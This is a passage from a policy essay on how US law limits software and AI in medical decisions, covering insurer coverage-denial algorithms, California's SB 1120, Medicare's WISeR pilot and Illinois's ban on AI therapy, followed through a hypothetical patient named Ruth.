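These results are strong evidence that the system has epistemic authority over many general physicians in diagnosis. If they carried over to real hospitals, a rule that barred physicians from even consulting the system could leave up to 47 more of every 100 very hard cases without the right diagnosis.

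The benchmark results may not fully carry over to real hospitals. The physicians worked alone, while hospitals often give such cases to specialists or teams. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also notes that the simulations didn't measure patients' health afterwards. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will talk to the system while physicians assess them independently.

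The study has less bearing on who should decide. In a simulation, the system can order a biopsy and receive the result without anyone undergoing it. A real patient might refuse the biopsy because she wouldn't want treatment whatever it found. After a perfect diagnosis, Ruth would still have to choose between surgery, injections and exercises. Accuracy is a reason for her surgeon to consult the system, but a score of 100 per cent wouldn't entitle the system or the surgeon to choose for her.

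### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Many older Americans receive Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, through private insurers' Medicare Advantage plans. In 2023 the families of two members who had died sued UnitedHealth, which runs such plans. According to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, the families claim that UnitedHealth used a tool called nH Predict to cut off payment and override physicians' decisions. The tool estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home.

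The company replies that the tool doesn't make coverage decisions. In a statement quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, it describes nH Predict as a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what help a patient may need. It says payment decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

That could be formally true even if the tool determined the outcome of most cases in practice. The news site STAT reported that managers had set staff a goal of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the days the algorithm projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. On a projected stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, staff had almost no room to depart from the projection. If it applied to an average, an employee who gave Ruth five extra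 days would have to offset them by shortening other patients' stays.

The plaintiffs also allege that patients who appeal win more than 90 per cent of the time, but that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. The first figure doesn't show that 90 per cent of all refusals are wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The low appeal rate is at least as worrying, because if 200 out of 100,000 refused patients appealed, 180 might win, but nobody would review the other 99,800 refusals.

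In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the breach of contract claim go ahead. UnitedHealth had told members in its documents that clinical staff and physicians made the coverage decisions. The court may therefore have to determine whether people or software made those decisions, which it can do without a special law on AI.

In March 2026 a magistrate judge granted, at least in part, the plaintiffs' requests for documents in six of seven categories. Those documents could show how often staff departed from the projections and what happened to staff who did. By August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence. *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) says one measure of damages is how much members overpaid for their insurance because of the alleged misconduct. The court had not yet decided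 whether the case could cover all affected members, or whether UnitedHealth had done anything wrong.

### California's rule on refusals

California had long required a clinician to make any decision to refuse care on medical grounds. Under the rule, as it appears in California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), "no individual" other than a competent licensed professional may deny or modify a request for care on those grounds. Software isn't an individual, so an insurer could have argued that the rule didn't cover software. SB 1120 removed that argument from January 2025 by forbidding software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity.

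Insurers may still use software to help with reviews, as Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers* explains. A tool can find the relevant scan in Ruth's records or flag that her request meets the criteria. The law covers algorithms and other software as well as AI, so an insurer can't avoid it by replacing a model with a simple table. A tool must also consider the patient's own history, not only data about groups.

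California's rule covers decisions that "modify" a request as well as those that "deny" it. If Ruth's surgeon requests 20 days of rehabilitation and software approves 12, the software has modified the request. The comparison is therefore between the care approved and the care the treating clinician requested. In home care, claimants could make a similar comparison useless by asking for all 168 hours in the week, but a surgeon who routinely asks for too much risks losing credibility with insurers.

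The law's supporters overstate one of their reasons. In a statement from the office of Senator Becker, who sponsored the bill, they argue that an algorithm doesn't fully know a patient's medical history and needs, but neither does an insurer's physician who has never met Ruth. The physician can, however, phone her surgeon, has to answer for the refusal and may lose a licence for a reckless one.

These safeguards don't help if the physician only signs off on what the software flags. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. SB 1120 requires the clinician to consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own circumstances, which nobody can do in a second. A regulator could check for reviews this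 short in the insurer's records of how long each file was open.

*The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox* (Kuzma, 2026) lists Washington, Texas and Arizona as states with laws against refusals by AI alone. The Texas law goes further and forbids insurers' reviewers to use an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly", although they may use one for administrative support. Like the French rule for courts, this avoids the difficulty of proving that a decision rested *solely* on software. It also makes it risky to show a reviewer any automated suggestion.

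### Plans that state law cannot reach

SB 1120 protects Ruth if she lives in California and buys her own policy there, but it may not if she gets her cover through a large employer. Many large employers pay their staff's medical bills from their own funds and hire an insurer only to process the claims. The federal Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) stops states from regulating these plans as insurance. Most Americans with health cover through their jobs are in such a plan.

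ERISA's own rules offer less protection. If a plan refuses a claim on medical grounds, whoever decides the appeal must consult a suitable health professional, but the rules don't require this for the first refusal. An employee who doesn't appeal may therefore never have a clinician look at her case.

Ruth would also lose the protection of SB 1120 when she turned 65 and joined Medicare. Federal law overrides almost all state rules on Medicare Advantage plans except those on licensing and financial soundness. She would still have some protection, because federal rules require a physician or another suitable professional to review these plans' refusals on medical grounds. But California could not enforce or strengthen that requirement.

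States also have no control over traditional Medicare, which the federal government runs itself. When the government announced a pilot that would use AI to review requests for care, Jones Day's *Coming January 2026 CMS Launches AI Program to Screen Prior Authorization Requests* (2025) warned of tension with state limits on AI. The pilot includes all three states on Kuzma's list, but their laws don't bind it.

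### Who decides in Medicare's pilot

The pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Until then, doctors treating patients in traditional Medicare rarely needed permission in advance. Now they must ask for it, or risk a review before payment, for a list of services that the government considers prone to waste, including steroid injections into the spine.

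Suppose Ruth is now 65, lives in Ohio and wants an injection. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), from the agency that runs Medicare, sets out what happens:

1. Her clinic sends a request to a private technology company that CMS has chosen for the state.
2. The company checks the request against Medicare's criteria, using its software and clinicians.
3. If the request meets the criteria, the company approves it, usually within three days.
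4. If it doesn't, a clinician working for the company must review the request and confirm this before the company refuses.

The clinic can resubmit the request as often as it likes and ask to discuss it with a clinician who knows the specialty. Companies may also refuse a request because of technical errors or missing documents.

In Medicare's WISeR pilot, a person at the company confirms each medical refusal before the company issues it. CMS maintains that licensed clinicians make every decision not to pay, according to Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, concluded in May that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" for some claims to the companies, according to Hanson (2026), *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*. Both descriptions can be correct because the clinicians work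 for the companies.

Formally, a refusal at this stage is only a forecast that Medicare won't pay. Ruth's clinic could still give her the injection, bill Medicare and appeal if it rejects the claim. DLA Piper (2026) explains that this is the only way to appeal. So if the clinic won't risk going unpaid, the forecast decides the outcome, because Ruth gets no injection and there is no rejected claim to appeal.

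The clinicians' independence is doubtful because of how the companies earn their money. A company receives a share of the spending it averts, and loses the payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. EFF, a digital rights group that sued for the pilot's records, found that poor quality scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 per cent. In the first three months, two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests, and one of them refused more than it approved.

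High refusal rates don't prove that software is making the decisions, or that the decisions are wrong. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett in the medical journal *JAMA*. Over the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by about 15 per cent in the pilot states compared with other states, and the other targeted services fell by about 20 per cent. Use of services outside the pilot didn't change significantly. Many patients gain little from these treatments, so some of the fall is probably good for them, but it's impossible to tell from the totals how many people like Ruth lost an injection that would have helped.

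CMS could learn more by hiding the software's recommendation from the companies' clinicians in a random sample of requests. It could also reimburse the companies for the cost of their reviews instead of paying them a share of the savings, as it already does with the regional contractors that normally process Medicare claims. This change would protect the clinicians' independence more than another rule requiring their signature.

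Many complaints concern delay, which a bar on automated refusals wouldn't prevent. In February CMS told the New Jersey company that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. Hanson reports that hospitals in Washington State said approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks.

In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot. A month earlier, a House committee had approved a ban on funding the pilot, but the bill containing the ban stalled. The temporary law that now funds the government expires on 11 December, so Congress may soon vote on the question again.

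### Therapy in Illinois

Illinois went further than California and barred AI from talking to patients as a therapist. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, is meant to ensure that qualified professionals deliver therapy (Illinois General Assembly, *Public Act 104-0054*). Another stated aim was to protect those professionals' jobs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025), but protecting jobs is a weaker reason to limit what patients may use.

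The act sorts a therapist's work into tasks that software may and may not do:

| Task | May software do it? |
|---|---|
| Booking appointments and sending bills | Yes |
| Keeping records and session notes | Yes, but recording or transcribing a session requires the client's written consent |
| Drafting a treatment plan | Yes, if a licensed professional reviews and approves it |
| Making therapeutic decisions independently | No |
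| Talking to the client as part of therapy | No |
| Detecting the client's emotions or mental state | No |

The licensed professional remains responsible for everything the software does. The treatment plan is the closest parallel to a benefits official's award, and it has the same weakness, because a therapist could approve a well-written plan after looking at it for ten seconds.

The ban on conversation is different because it covers advice as well as decisions. Ruth may ask a chatbot whether to have surgery, but an Illinois therapist may not let one counsel her about her low mood, even if she consents. The best argument for treating therapy differently is that the conversation is the treatment. A bad reply can harm someone in despair immediately, whereas bad advice about surgery does no harm until Ruth acts on it, and she can ask her surgeon first.

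The act still allows self-help tools that don't claim to be therapy. According to the law firm HeplerBroom, providers must not advertise these tools as therapy. Companies in other states can't offer AI therapy to people in Illinois either, but people there can still describe their worst thoughts to a general-purpose chatbot. The state's professional regulator can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation, which is a serious threat to a small clinic but much less of one to a large technology company.

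This could push people from tools designed for therapy to tools that weren't. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that Ash, a therapy chatbot, had become unavailable in Illinois. Its maker complained that the law banned apps like Ash but left general chatbots free to cause harm. The company had an interest in saying so, but it described the gap accurately.

Nevada passed a similar law in 2025. It bars companies from claiming that an AI system can provide mental health care and limits how therapists may use AI. Utah regulates mental health chatbots instead of banning them, for example by requiring them to disclose that they aren't human. California has a narrower rule, sponsored by the California Medical Association, against AI systems that mislead patients into thinking they are dealing with a licensed health professional.

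The main objection to a ban is that many people can't get a therapist. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults to either a chatbot called Therabot or a waiting list. Among Therabot users with depression, symptoms fell by 51 per cent on average, considerably more than among those on the waiting list. The trial doesn't show that Therabot is as good as a therapist, and researchers monitored the conversations for signs of danger. But the waiting list is the right comparison for a patient who can't get an appointment.

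A legislature could allow chatbots that have passed such a trial, as long as a licensed professional monitors them and can step in. The Illinois act doesn't make that exception.

### Ruth under three rules

Each rule allows software to do something useful for Ruth, and each can fail her in its own way:

| Rule | What software may do | What it may not do | How the rule could fail Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
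| Consent to treatment | Recommend surgery | Make the choice for her | The system leaves out a risk that she would care about |
| California's rule on insurance | Approve 20 days of rehabilitation | Refuse them, or approve only 12 | A clinician signs the refusal unread, or state law doesn't cover her plan |
| Illinois's rule on therapy | Write up her sessions and draft a plan | Counsel her | No therapist can see her for three months |

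The rules aren't interchangeable. If consent governed insurance, Ruth could decide how much other policyholders paid for her care. If the Illinois rule governed diagnosis, MAI-DxO couldn't question patients, so Microsoft couldn't run its planned study in Boston.

If California's rule applied to therapy, software could offer Ruth a conversation tonight, and only a clinician could turn her away. The rule would suit therapy better than it first appears, but it assumes that an approval does the patient no harm. That is usually true of 20 days' rehabilitation, but a therapy chatbot could harm Ruth by missing a sign that she is thinking of suicide.
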